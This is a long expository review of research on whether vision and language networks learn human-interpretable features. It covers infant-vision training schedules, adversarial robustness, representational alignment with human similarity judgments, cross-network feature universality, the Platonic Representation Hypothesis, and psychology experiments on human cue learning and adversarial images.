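Newborn babies see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, whereas networks are usually trained on sharp photographs from the start. Several groups have tried to make networks' early training images more like what babies see. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), for example, describes a training schedule that begins with heavily blurred images and halves the blur every few passes through the data. The blur is meant to hide fine texture at first, so that the network has to rely on overall shape.

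Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used decades of measurements of human eyesight to simulate how sharpness, contrast and colour develop from birth to age 25. A standard ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs chose shape 34% of the time in the test with combined pictures. The version of the training that most favoured shape raised this to 90%, within the human range. A milder version reached 70% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 63% to 65%, so more human-like preferences need not reduce accuracy.

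Blur mattered less than expected. Simulating the development of sharpness alone gave a shape preference of only 41%, while simulating that of contrast alone gave 73%. To simulate poor contrast, Lu and colleagues broke each image into waves and deleted those below a certain strength. The strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, so deleting the weak ones mostly removes texture. Blurring removes only fine detail, so it leaves coarse but faint texture in place.

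The order of training mattered too. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of development at random, the network saw the same range of degraded images but developed a weaker preference for shape. In the normal order, the preference appeared early and persisted as the images became sharper. This complicates the enforced-invariance view, because by the end of training very little was forcing the network to ignore texture, but it had already built its later features on shape.

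A harder test used scenes whose elements together form an abstract shape, such as a landscape arranged to look like a larger object. The standard network identified the shape 8.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for a network trained on repainted photographs and 36.2% for the network with simulated infant vision. A network can therefore strongly prefer shape in the combined pictures without being able to recognise shape in general. Training on repainted photographs had only taught the network to ignore certain textures.

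### Training networks to resist attacks

Developers can also build an invariance directly into the training goal. The usual goal is to make the average error as small as possible. Training for robustness replaces each image with the version that causes the greatest error, within some limit on the size of the change:

minimise E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)]

Here x is an image, y is its label, L is the error, and δ is any permitted change. If the permitted changes are too small for people to notice, using a pattern that such a change can reverse does not reduce the error that training minimizes. Training therefore strongly discourages the network from using the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found.

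What remains seems easier for people to recognise. Hermann and colleagues cite several studies in which images generated to maximise a robust network's confidence in a class looked more like recognisable objects than those from standard networks. These images show that the network's representation of a class has become more human-like overall, but not that people could interpret each of the features behind it.

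The effect is also limited to the changes the developers had in mind. Hermann and colleagues note that robust networks can still be vulnerable to other imperceptible changes. A network may also have to give up sound features to become robust. On Mouton and colleagues' tissue slides, the robust network was about 12 percentage points less accurate than the standard one when the images were clear. If some of the patterns it lost were real signs of disease, training it to be readable made it worse at recognizing the disease.

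Lu and colleagues made a network more robust to attacks without training it on them. Simulated infant vision raised its accuracy under one strong attack from 11% to 39%. Networks trained on attacks did well against similar attacks but less well against random noise. These results suggest that people's insensitivity to tiny changes may partly be a by-product of learning from coarse structure first, and that a network can acquire it the same way.

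### Which changes make networks group images as people do

Much of the other evidence concerns human alignment, meaning how closely the similarities between a network's representations of inputs match people's similarity judgments. Alignment is only indirectly related to whether people can interpret individual features. Rotating the representations preserves all the similarities but can turn each neuron into a mixture of features, like the neurons that store sums and differences. A network could therefore match people's similarity judgments exactly and still have neurons that nobody can interpret.

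Muttenthaler and colleagues, who found that size and architecture hardly mattered, compared vision networks using an odd-one-out task. People saw three photographs and picked the one least like the other two. For each network, the researchers found the two photographs with the most similar representations and counted the third as the network's choice. Because people often disagree, even a perfect model could match only about 67% of their choices, while guessing would match 33%.

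A network's accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to its agreement with people, with a correlation of only 0.10. The training goal made a difference even among networks that learned without labels. Networks that learned to give similar representations to altered copies of a photograph agreed with people much more than those that learned to tell how far a photograph had been rotated or to solve it as a jigsaw puzzle. The first goal directly rewards a network for ignoring differences that people also tend to ignore, such as a change of colour or framing.

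The networks often contained the right information in the wrong proportions. Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a linear transformation for each network, which stretches, shrinks and mixes the dimensions of its representation, to bring its choices closer to people's. They turned similarities into probabilities with this formula, where S₁₂ is the similarity between the first two photographs:

P(3 is the odd one out) = exp(S₁₂) / [exp(S₁₂) + exp(S₁₃) + exp(S₂₃)]

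For example, if the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the model gives the third photograph a 67% chance of being the odd one out. The transformation that best predicted people's choices for some photographs also improved agreement with human judgments on new photographs and in two other datasets. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover this way, but those related to sport or royalty were not. Royalty depends largely on social convention, so a network is unlikely to learn it from appearance alone. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that networks would lack concepts of this kind.

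Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, compared networks with recordings of brain activity. They trained three networks with the same design and the same number of images, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. The type of image affected how well the networks' activity predicted brain activity. Network size had only a slight effect. A network with 1.1 billion adjustable weights scored 0.107 and one with 21 million scored 0.096, while an untrained network scored about 0.03. Since the people in the scanner were looking at everyday scenes, the network trained on cells was at a disadvantage. Its features might have been a much better match for those of a biologist looking at cells.

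Networks can learn some human-like features without human labels. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) compares nine networks with people's reaction times in a task that depends on which parts of a scene belong to the same object. Networks that separated objects more clearly in their representations predicted the reaction times better. The best had trained without labels, by learning to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image, and networks trained on labels did worse. Objects therefore look like a good candidate for a natural abstraction. But people tend to photograph objects whole and near the centre, so their choice of photographs may have helped the networks.

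Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 language models which of two things was more similar to a third. Models with instruction tuning, extra training to follow people's requests, matched human judgments significantly better than models without it. The total number of weights had limited influence, although some architectural details, such as the width of certain layers, also predicted the match. The tuned models may have matched better only because they were trained to answer questions, which is how the study measured concepts. An untuned model may answer badly even if its concepts are much like people's.

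### Training on human judgments

Researchers can also train networks directly to match human judgments of similarity. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) developed AligNet, a method that does this without collecting an enormous number of human judgments. They first adjusted a large vision model until it predicted people's odd-one-out choices almost as well as the disagreement between people allows. They used this "teacher" model to sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters and predict the odd one out in a large number of new sets of three. They then trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's predictions, including its uncertainty.

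The researchers tested the networks on new human judgments at three levels. The original networks did best at spotting which of three photographs belonged to a different class from the other two, and some agreed with people more than 90% of the time. They did much worse when all three photographs came from very different categories. On these broad distinctions, a standard classifier agreed with people only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

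This fits the original training goal. To label photographs correctly, a network has to tell a lizard from a fern, but it doesn't have to represent lizards as more like dogs than like ferns. After training with AligNet, all the networks agreed with the majority human answer on broad distinctions 66% to 69% of the time, more often than individual people agreed with one another (62%). The networks' representations also became more similar to one another.

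AligNet networks also did better on several practical tests. Given one labelled example of each class, they classified new images more accurately than they had before alignment in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the test photographs showed subtypes that were not in the training set, such as new breeds of dog. The natural abstraction hypothesis would attribute these gains to human concepts picking out real regularities. A more modest explanation is that people chose the classes in these tests, which gave an advantage to networks that group things as people do. A fairer test would use outcomes that nobody had sorted into categories, such as which materials will crack under stress.

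Choosing more natural training data did not have the same effect. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on Ecoset, a collection designed to reflect the objects that matter in people's lives. These networks had severe difficulty matching human judgments. What a network had to learn about the objects apparently mattered more than which kinds of object were in the data.

People also don't have a single set of similarities for a network to match. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The dog is the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. But people who also saw a picture of a deer chose the canoe, presumably because the deer made them think of animals. Allowing similarities to change with context improved predictions of people's choices by up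 to 15%, and it helped even for networks already trained with AligNet. A network with one fixed representation can therefore match people only on average. If people group things differently in different contexts, a feature that looks senseless in one context might make sense in another.

### Eight classes instead of a thousand

AligNet needs a large body of human judgments to start with. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, got a similar benefit from much cruder information. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs but replaced the 1,000 classes with 2 to 64 broad ones.

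To create the broad classes, they took an existing network and found the direction in which its representations of the photographs varied most. They split the photographs in half along this direction. Splitting them again along a second direction gave four classes, and a third gave eight. With eight classes, each photograph's label consisted of three yes-or-no answers, or three bits, whereas a label with 1,000 possible values can carry about ten bits.

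When networks were trained on as few as eight of these classes, their similarities fitted activity in the higher visual areas of people and macaques at least as well as those of the standard 1,000-class network. These networks fitted human similarity judgments better than every other network tested, including much larger ones. Mehta and Bonner also trained networks with broad classes on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the usual number. These still agreed with people better than a 1,000-class network trained on all the photographs.

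The choice of broad classes mattered. When Mehta and Bonner made the splits from raw pixels, the classes reflected properties such as brightness and contrast, and the networks fitted the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. The photographs, architecture and training procedure were the same, so the difference must come from the labels. This result is some of the clearest evidence for the enforced-invariance view. A network can sort pictures by brightness without learning anything about animals or vehicles, and human-like features did not appear when the goal required only that kind of sorting.

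The view works less well for the earliest stages of vision. In the early visual areas of the human brain, trained networks fitted the recordings about as well as untrained ones, and in the first visual area of macaques the untrained network fitted best. The architecture alone seems to produce features like those of early vision, because convolution applies the same local detectors everywhere. Training goals matter mainly for the later features that distinguish kinds of things.

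A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can point to how little information the training labels contained. Three bits cannot specify the similarities among 1,854 kinds of object, but the networks came to separate animals, food and vehicles without being trained on labels for those categories. If human-like categories were one arbitrary option among many, so little information should not have been enough to produce them. On this reading, the world already has the structure, and the training goal only has to keep the network from learning something simpler, like brightness, instead.

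However, the three bits draw on more human knowledge than their number suggests. The main labels came from two networks, one trained on the 1,000 human classes and the other on photographs with captions. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that a label's size limits only how much information it can carry, not how much the original network had to learn to draw the boundaries. They also tried eight classes defined by hand, according to whether something is natural or manufactured, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. Networks trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network on brain activity and beat it on similarity judgments. But these distinctions also came from people, who chose them because they are known to organise the human visual system.

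The measure may also favour broad classes. Most pairs among the 1,854 objects come from different categories, so a network can score well by separating animals from tools even if it confuses one animal with another. Mehta and Bonner found that the eight-class network did better in each of ten categories. But they compared each object with objects from all the categories, so it remains unclear whether the network's finer distinctions resemble people's. They accept that recognising particular kinds of thing must require further learning.

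Classes derived from DINOv3, a network trained without labels or captions, gave similar results, which is the best reply to the objection about human knowledge. But DINOv3's training photographs came from sources such as public Instagram posts and street views, so people had still chosen what to photograph. The satellite and cell networks of Raugel and colleagues could provide a stricter test. Researchers could use one of them to divide everyday photographs into eight classes, then train a new network on those classes. If the new network still grouped objects as people do, neither human labels nor human photography could explain the boundaries between the classes.

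## Comparisons of features across many networks

A concept that people merely lack should recur in separately trained networks, while an accident of training should not. Researchers can therefore check whether a feature recurs to learn something about its origin, even before anyone understands it. Mahner and colleagues did this with 162 vision networks and found that most of the features people could not interpret did not recur.

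### Matching features between networks

Individual neurons are hard to match across networks, because the twelfth neuron in one has no particular relation to the twelfth in another. Mahner and colleagues instead compared how the networks group the same images. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. The networks included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, in which distant parts of an image can influence each other directly. Some networks had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone.

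For each network, they took the activity z in the last layer before the output and calculated how similar it was for every pair of images:

S(i, j) = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 if the network represents two images identically and falls towards 0 as the representations move apart. The constant σ sets how fast it falls.

They then approximated each network's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. A dimension gives every image a score w that cannot be negative, and two images count as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions:

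S(i, j) ≈ wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + … + wᵢ₅₀wⱼ₅₀

One dimension might give high scores to pictures of food and low scores to everything else. No score is negative, so dimensions can only add to a similarity, which tends to make them easier to interpret.

Every dimension is a list of scores for the same photographs, so dimensions from different networks can be compared directly. For each pair of networks, Mahner and colleagues matched every dimension in one with exactly one in the other, choosing the matches that gave the highest total agreement. They measured the agreement between two lists of scores, u and v, by their squared cosine:

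s(u, v) = (u · v)² / (‖u‖² ‖v‖²)

This is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no image scores above zero on both. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 networks:

U = (1/161) × Σ s(dimension, its match in each other network)

Unrelated lists of positive numbers also agree somewhat. Mahner and colleagues therefore shuffled the images to estimate how much agreement would arise by chance, and rescaled each s so that chance agreement was roughly 0.

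For example, suppose one network has a dimension that scores 1 for each of 100 dogs and 100 cats, while another has separate dimensions for the dogs and the cats. The best match then has an agreement of 100² / (200 × 100) = 0.5, before the correction for chance. Both networks distinguish these animals from everything else, but they group them differently. Low agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one network has learned something peculiar.

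The universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54 and averaged about 0.2. Even the highest score was below 0.84, the typical agreement between repeated decompositions of a single network. But some dimensions agreed at only 0.23 when Mahner and colleagues decomposed the same network again, so a few of the lowest universality scores are probably products of the method.

### Do uninterpretable features recur?

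Raters judged 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no shared concept or appearance in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped images by an object or concept, sometimes together with a visual appearance. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of universality.

A check without human raters gave a similar result. Mahner and colleagues tried to predict each dimension's scores using only a language model's representations of the objects' names. These predictions were more accurate for more universal dimensions, with a correlation of 0.62. Predictions from simple image statistics, such as brightness and contrast, were no better for universal dimensions than for others. The link between universality and interpretability also held in three earlier layers of the networks, where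 raters judged another 2,098 dimensions.

Raters found very few dimensions that recurred across vision networks but made no sense to them. They should have found many if the networks shared many concepts that people lack. This is good evidence that such shared concepts do not explain most uninterpretable features, at least among features that this method can detect.

It is weaker evidence that the uninterpretable dimensions are accidents. Some may be mixtures, like the one of dogs and cats, but of less obviously related things. Others may reflect a subtle visual property that many people overlook. Raters who disagreed with a majority verdict of "visual" most often chose "neither". Mahner and colleagues also did not compare large numbers of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, so a "model-specific" dimension could come from the network's design, its data, or chance.

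Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and measured how much less accurately the rest reconstructed a network's similarities between images. The loss had almost no correlation with how universal the removed dimension was (0.01), so someone who understood only the universal dimensions would miss much of how a network groups images. But a dimension can affect these similarities without helping the network label photographs correctly. To tell whether the model-specific dimensions are spurious, researchers would have to test how well each one predicts the right answer on new data.

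The method is also likely to miss the invisible patterns behind adversarial examples, even though some of these patterns recur in other networks. A property that varies only slightly between photographs barely changes the similarities, so it is unlikely to get one of the 50 dimensions. Mahner and colleagues add that their decomposition cannot recover features in superposition or concepts that a network encodes at several levels of abstraction. The 4% figure therefore applies only to the broad groupings that dominate a network's similarities.

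### Recurrence without learning

Networks can share features without having learned anything, because similar processing of the same photographs can produce shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues applied the same analysis to 79 architectures with random weights. These untrained networks had an average universality of 0.223 when scored against one another, slightly above the trained networks' average of 0.196. The two averages come from different sets of networks, so the small gap between them means little.

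These shared dimensions resemble the artefacts that Buckner describes, which depend on the instrument as well as on the world. They were quite different from the dimensions that trained networks share. The untrained networks averaged only 0.047 when scored against the trained ones, while random noise averaged 0.030. A feature that recurs across networks is therefore evidence of a learned concept only if researchers can rule out that the architecture produced it.

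Comparisons with brains help to rule this out. Mahner and colleagues used the dimensions to predict recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. Among trained networks, those with more universal dimensions made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.06 among untrained networks.

The more universal dimensions also matched human judgments better. Given three objects, the more universal half of a network's dimensions matched a person's choice of the odd one out 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the less universal half and 33% for guessing. Untrained networks did barely better than guessing overall, but those with more universal dimensions did better than the rest (a correlation of 0.67). Some of the agreement with human judgments may therefore come from the architecture and the images.

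Mahner and colleagues build on studies by Hosseini and colleagues (2024) and by Chen and Bonner (2025), which found that structure shared across networks matches the visual cortex better than structure specific to one network. Those studies did not establish what the shared structure contains. An earlier study by Mahner and other colleagues (2025) found that visual properties, rather than concepts, dominated the dimensions of a small set of networks. That finding is compatible with the larger study, in which raters judged only 19% of the dimensions from the last layer to be purely conceptual, though these were concentrated among the universal ones.

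### What makes a network's features universal

Mahner and colleagues averaged the universality of each network's 50 dimensions and looked for design choices that raised or lowered this average. The average did not correlate reliably with the number of weights (0.08) or with accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). They also compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | Networks | Result |
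|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | No significant difference |
| ImageNet or a larger version of it | 12 | No significant difference |
| Large collections of images with captions | 7 | Less variation than in a random set of seven networks |
| Goal of training without labels | 10 | Higher for goals that compare images than for rotation and jigsaw puzzles, but not significantly |
| Visual task, with the same architecture and photographs | 23 | Highest for recognising objects and scenes, then for 3D, geometric and 2D tasks |
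| Subject of the photographs, with the same architecture and goal | 4 | Faces 0.056, scenes 0.086, two sets of varied objects 0.102 and 0.106 |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, which they regard as a general property of learned visual representations. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, since very different networks apparently learn some of the same interpretable groupings.

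The last two rows of the table fit the enforced-invariance view better. The 23 networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs, so their differences must come mainly from the task. The kind of task explained about 60% of the variation among them. Removing noise from an image, the task with the lowest universality, doesn't require identifying what the image shows. The network trained on faces used more than twice as many photographs as the one trained on ImageNet, so a lack of data doesn't explain its low score. Mahner and colleagues caution that the datasets also differed in size and composition, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of variety.

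Training networks to match human judgments also raised their universality, making them more like other networks. Mahner and colleagues tested nine networks before and after training with AligNet. Universality rose in eight of the nine, and the average rose from 0.203 to 0.258.

One explanation is that people and networks are converging on real regularities. Another is that most of the other networks had already learned from human choices, through labels, captions or the selection of photographs. Universality measures how common a dimension is among the sampled networks, so a sample of networks built for human purposes will tend to favour human categories. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are biased towards tasks people find useful and that their photographs show everyday objects.

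The results were stable in three checks. Scores barely changed when calculated from a random fifth of the networks, and the ranking of networks stayed largely the same with a different set of photographs and when whole families of architecture were removed. But removing an architecture does not remove the influence of human labels. A harder test would be to calculate universality using only networks trained without labels or captions, preferably on images that people hadn't composed.

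### Why other studies found that data and goals matter

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on human alignment by Muttenthaler and colleagues and by Mehta and Bonner, in which the data or the training goal made a large difference.

One line of research measures human alignment, which is agreement with people, and the other measures universality, which is agreement with other networks. Networks with more universal dimensions predicted human choices better (a correlation of 0.76), but this leaves over 40% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other.

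The measures also treat a feature's weight differently. Doubling all of a dimension's scores leaves its squared cosine unchanged, so universality is largely unaffected by how heavily a network relies on the dimension. Human alignment depends on that weight. If two networks both had dimensions for animals and for colour, the one that gave more weight to colour would probably be less aligned with people. Training could therefore greatly affect human alignment by changing these weights, while leaving many of the same dimensions in place.

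Differences in the range of data also matter. Mahner and colleagues compared ImageNet with a larger version of ImageNet, and large web collections with one another, all of which contain a wide variety of everyday things. Raugel and colleagues compared everyday photographs with satellite images and microscope images of cells, which differ much more. The closest equivalent in the universality study is the network trained on faces, which had the lowest score in its group.

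Some comparisons included too few networks to detect anything but very large effects. Among networks trained without labels, those trained to compare images scored higher on universality, as they had on human alignment. The gap was large, at 1.76 standard deviations, but with only ten networks it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The result is therefore not evidence that the training goal doesn't matter.

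The conflict is therefore mostly only apparent. Many combinations of architecture, data and goal lead to similar broad groupings, as long as the images are varied and the goal requires the network to tell kinds of things apart. When either condition fails, the groupings become less universal. Researchers still disagree about why networks form similar groupings under these conditions. The similarity comes from structure in the world according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, and from demands that most current training happens to share according to the enforced-invariance view.

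### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Convergence would be more impressive between networks that learn from different kinds of data. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. This resembles the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it doesn't imply that people can understand what the networks share.

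Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that image's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten images. More capable language models had more matches with vision networks.

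The overlap was small in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of networks, meaning that on average about 1.35 of the ten neighbours were the same, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons that some measures of similarity can also rise without any convergence. When representations have many dimensions relative to the number of images, even unrelated ones look somewhat alike on measures that use all the similarities at once. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects can raise their similarity scores.

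To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images so that they no longer matched their captions, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, to see what scores chance would produce. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares all the similarities, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of overlap between neighbours. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which things are close together but not about the distances between them, which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

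Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the agreement about neighbours extends to fine detail. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two networks because there is only one other car. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 images to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars in the collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision network might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same model of car.

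Overlap fell much less in the larger collections for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models, remaining between 0.35 and 0.62. Longer captions improved the match between images and text, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently.

These details matter for interpretability because different vision networks represent them in similar ways. Language models do not reproduce them even from long descriptions, but people may still recognize them. For example, anyone can see that two cars are in the same pose, though few captions would mention it. An automated method that relies on written descriptions could give such a feature a low interpretability score even though a person looking at the pictures would understand it at once.

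*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the agreement is limited to close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each representation with the shortest possible set of links, and found that the more capable the networks were, the more of these links they shared. Agreement weakened as the researchers required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

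Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that such a set of links always joins each item to its nearest neighbour. In the networks they studied, these links made up about 88% of the agreement, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They also show that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend, because the chance level for the best pair of layers varies between networks. When Shi, Han and colleagues chose the layers in advance, similarity across the whole representation still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

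Shi and colleagues also have a partial explanation for the falling overlap. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the original image, so the test becomes stricter. This is a fair point about the raw figures, but pairs of vision networks did far better on the same test, so the difference between images and text still needs explaining.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations rather than a shared grasp of reality, and suggests examining how networks use their representations in tasks. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that even networks that behave alike can represent things very differently inside. If two networks both recognised dogs perfectly, a researcher who understood one might still have to start again with the other.

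### Language models and greater capability

The comparisons of language models mostly concern whole representations, so they are less informative about individual features. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models the same captions and compared how they ranked the similarities between images of the same class. The models agreed closely on this fine detail, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but they had probably learned from much of the same text. Their agreement also doesn't show that people could interpret the individual features involved.

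Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, came closer to comparing features. They used sparse autoencoders to decompose the activity of various language and vision models, then compared how the models related the same items before and after decomposition. The decomposed representations were typically more alike than the original activity. One would expect this if networks learn many of the same features but combine them differently, so some apparent differences between networks may come from how features are mixed and would disappear with a better decomposition.

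Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models agreed more with text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for comparison, about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggested that the error in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. Part of what looks peculiar to one model may therefore result from too few training examples. Such peculiarities should become less common as training data grow, but there will always be some things with few examples in the data.

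More capable models are not necessarily more alike in every respect. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer came with a closer match to vision networks. The trend toward closer matches partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense language tests. They used one family of vision networks throughout, which could have limited the match. These results, and the lack of any link between universality and size or accuracy in vision networks, give little support to the idea that greater capability alone will make features converge. They also don't show that features are becoming stranger, because a language model could move away from a vision network's categories while staying close to the ones people use in speech.

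## Laboratory tests of what people can see and learn

Comparing networks can show that a feature recurs, but not why people fail to understand it. People may be unable to see the feature, or they may see it clearly and still not learn what it predicts. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly with images.

### Visible cues that people do not learn

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people to sort artificial objects into five categories. Each object consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five straight bars, and the layout of the bars gave each category its own shape. A second cue identified the category too. Depending on the experiment, this was the colour and position of a single patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. All other details varied at random.

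In each experiment, 25 people saw 300 training images for a second each, guessed the category of each one and were then told the right answer. They also took regular tests on new images, without feedback. Some test images had both cues, as in training. Others had the shape from one category and the second cue from another. The rest had only one cue. When the cues conflicted, the researchers counted the answer that matched the shape as correct, so the pattern of scores shows which cue a person had learned.

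| Cue learned | Both cues | Conflicting cues | Shape only | Second cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Low |
| Second cue | High | Low | Low | High |
| Both | High | Medium | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low | Low |

When the second cue was a patch, a bar's colour or the size of the patches, people learned only the shape. On images with only the second cue, they scored 20% to 24%, and guessing would give 20%. Malhotra and colleagues then scrambled the bars in a fifth of the training images, so the shape predicted the category only 80% of the time while the second cue always did. People still scored 18% to 24% on the second cue alone.

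The colour of the whole object was the exception. When both cues were fully reliable, 13 of the 25 people relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape. When colour was more reliable, only 7 relied on shape. Almost nobody learned both cues, and nobody seemed to switch from one to the other during training.

The training images contained enough information to learn both cues. A statistical model that started with no preferences learned them together by counting how often each property occurred in each category. The convolutional network ResNet50 favoured the second cue even when shape was equally reliable, and relied on it almost exclusively when it was more reliable than shape.

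Malhotra and colleagues also tested a network that had been trained on repainted photographs to prefer shape. It made more use of the objects' shapes, but only while shape was as reliable as the second cue. Once the second cue was more reliable, the network relied on that cue instead, even when the researchers trained only the last of its 50 layers and froze the rest. The frozen layers must therefore have kept information about bars and patches that the network had previously given little weight. In the experiments with simulated infant vision, a preference for shape survived later training, but that training used ordinary photographs, in which shape is still a useful cue.

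### Why eyesight does not explain the failure

People could see the cues they failed to learn. In a pilot study, Malhotra and colleagues highlighted one patch in an image, removed the image, and asked people to click on the same position in a new image. The typical click missed the centre of the correct patch by only a quarter of the patch's width.

People failed to learn some cues even without competition from shape. In a further experiment, the objects had no consistent shape, and each group of ten people had a single cue to find. After 500 training images, the group that had to use the colour of the whole object scored 99%, and the group that had to use patch size scored 52%. The groups that had to use a bar's colour or a single patch scored 21% and 17%, no better than guessing. The network learned all four cues.

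Malhotra and colleagues then told new participants what kind of cue to look for, showed them examples with the cue highlighted, tripled the viewing time and offered a larger bonus. The results hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the task overloads human working memory, a limit that a network doesn't have. To discover which bar colour goes with a category, a person may have to remember all five colours in one image, compare them with those in later images of the same category, and eliminate the ones that don't recur.

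These cues are nevertheless easy to describe. Someone who knew that a red bar meant the first category and a blue bar the second could presumably sort the images at once, and participants might have worked out the rule with pencil and paper. Failure to learn a feature from examples and feedback is therefore weak evidence that people cannot understand it. A researcher who looks for what a neuron's most activating images have in common faces much the same task as these participants, and could easily miss a simple, visible answer.

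People can learn some local details. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025), participants learned to sort pictures of fish that varied in six features. How quickly they learned depended more on which feature they happened to pick than on how many features predicted the category, and the side fin was the most noticeable. Malhotra and colleagues allow that some people might have switched to a better cue, such as patch size, with much more training. Their experiments lasted a few hundred images, whereas a radiologist may study scans for years.

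### Guessing a network's answer

Researchers chose the cues in the artificial objects, but adversarial images can be used to test cues that networks use without anyone having planned them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can tell what a network identifies in such images. Many of the images were fooling images, which are abstract patterns that a network labels as familiar objects with high confidence. One was a round golden blob that the network labeled a bagel.

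In the first of eight experiments, people chose between the network's label for each of 48 fooling images and a label taken at random from another image. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of people picked it more often than chance. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for an image it labeled "bagel", 91% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. When people had to choose from all 48 labels, 88% agreed with it more often than chance.

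Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often people agree with the network. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing would produce one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if participants were blindfolded, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so about 45% (26 + 37/2) would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 real participants who chose from 48 labels matched the network on even half the images.

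Average agreement gives a more modest picture of the same data:

| Images and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, match one of eight to a label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine options | 16% | 11% |
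| Photographs with a small patch of noise, two options | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two options | 60% | 50% |

Agreement was still above chance in every case, but Dujmović and colleagues attribute much of it to educated guessing. The network labelled one fooling image, which contained a bright orange curve, a volcano. Given random alternatives, "volcano" is a sensible guess. The researchers replaced the alternatives with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also match an orange curve. Across ten images, such replacements reduced agreement from 50% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its own labels, even though it could also have chosen any of these alternatives.

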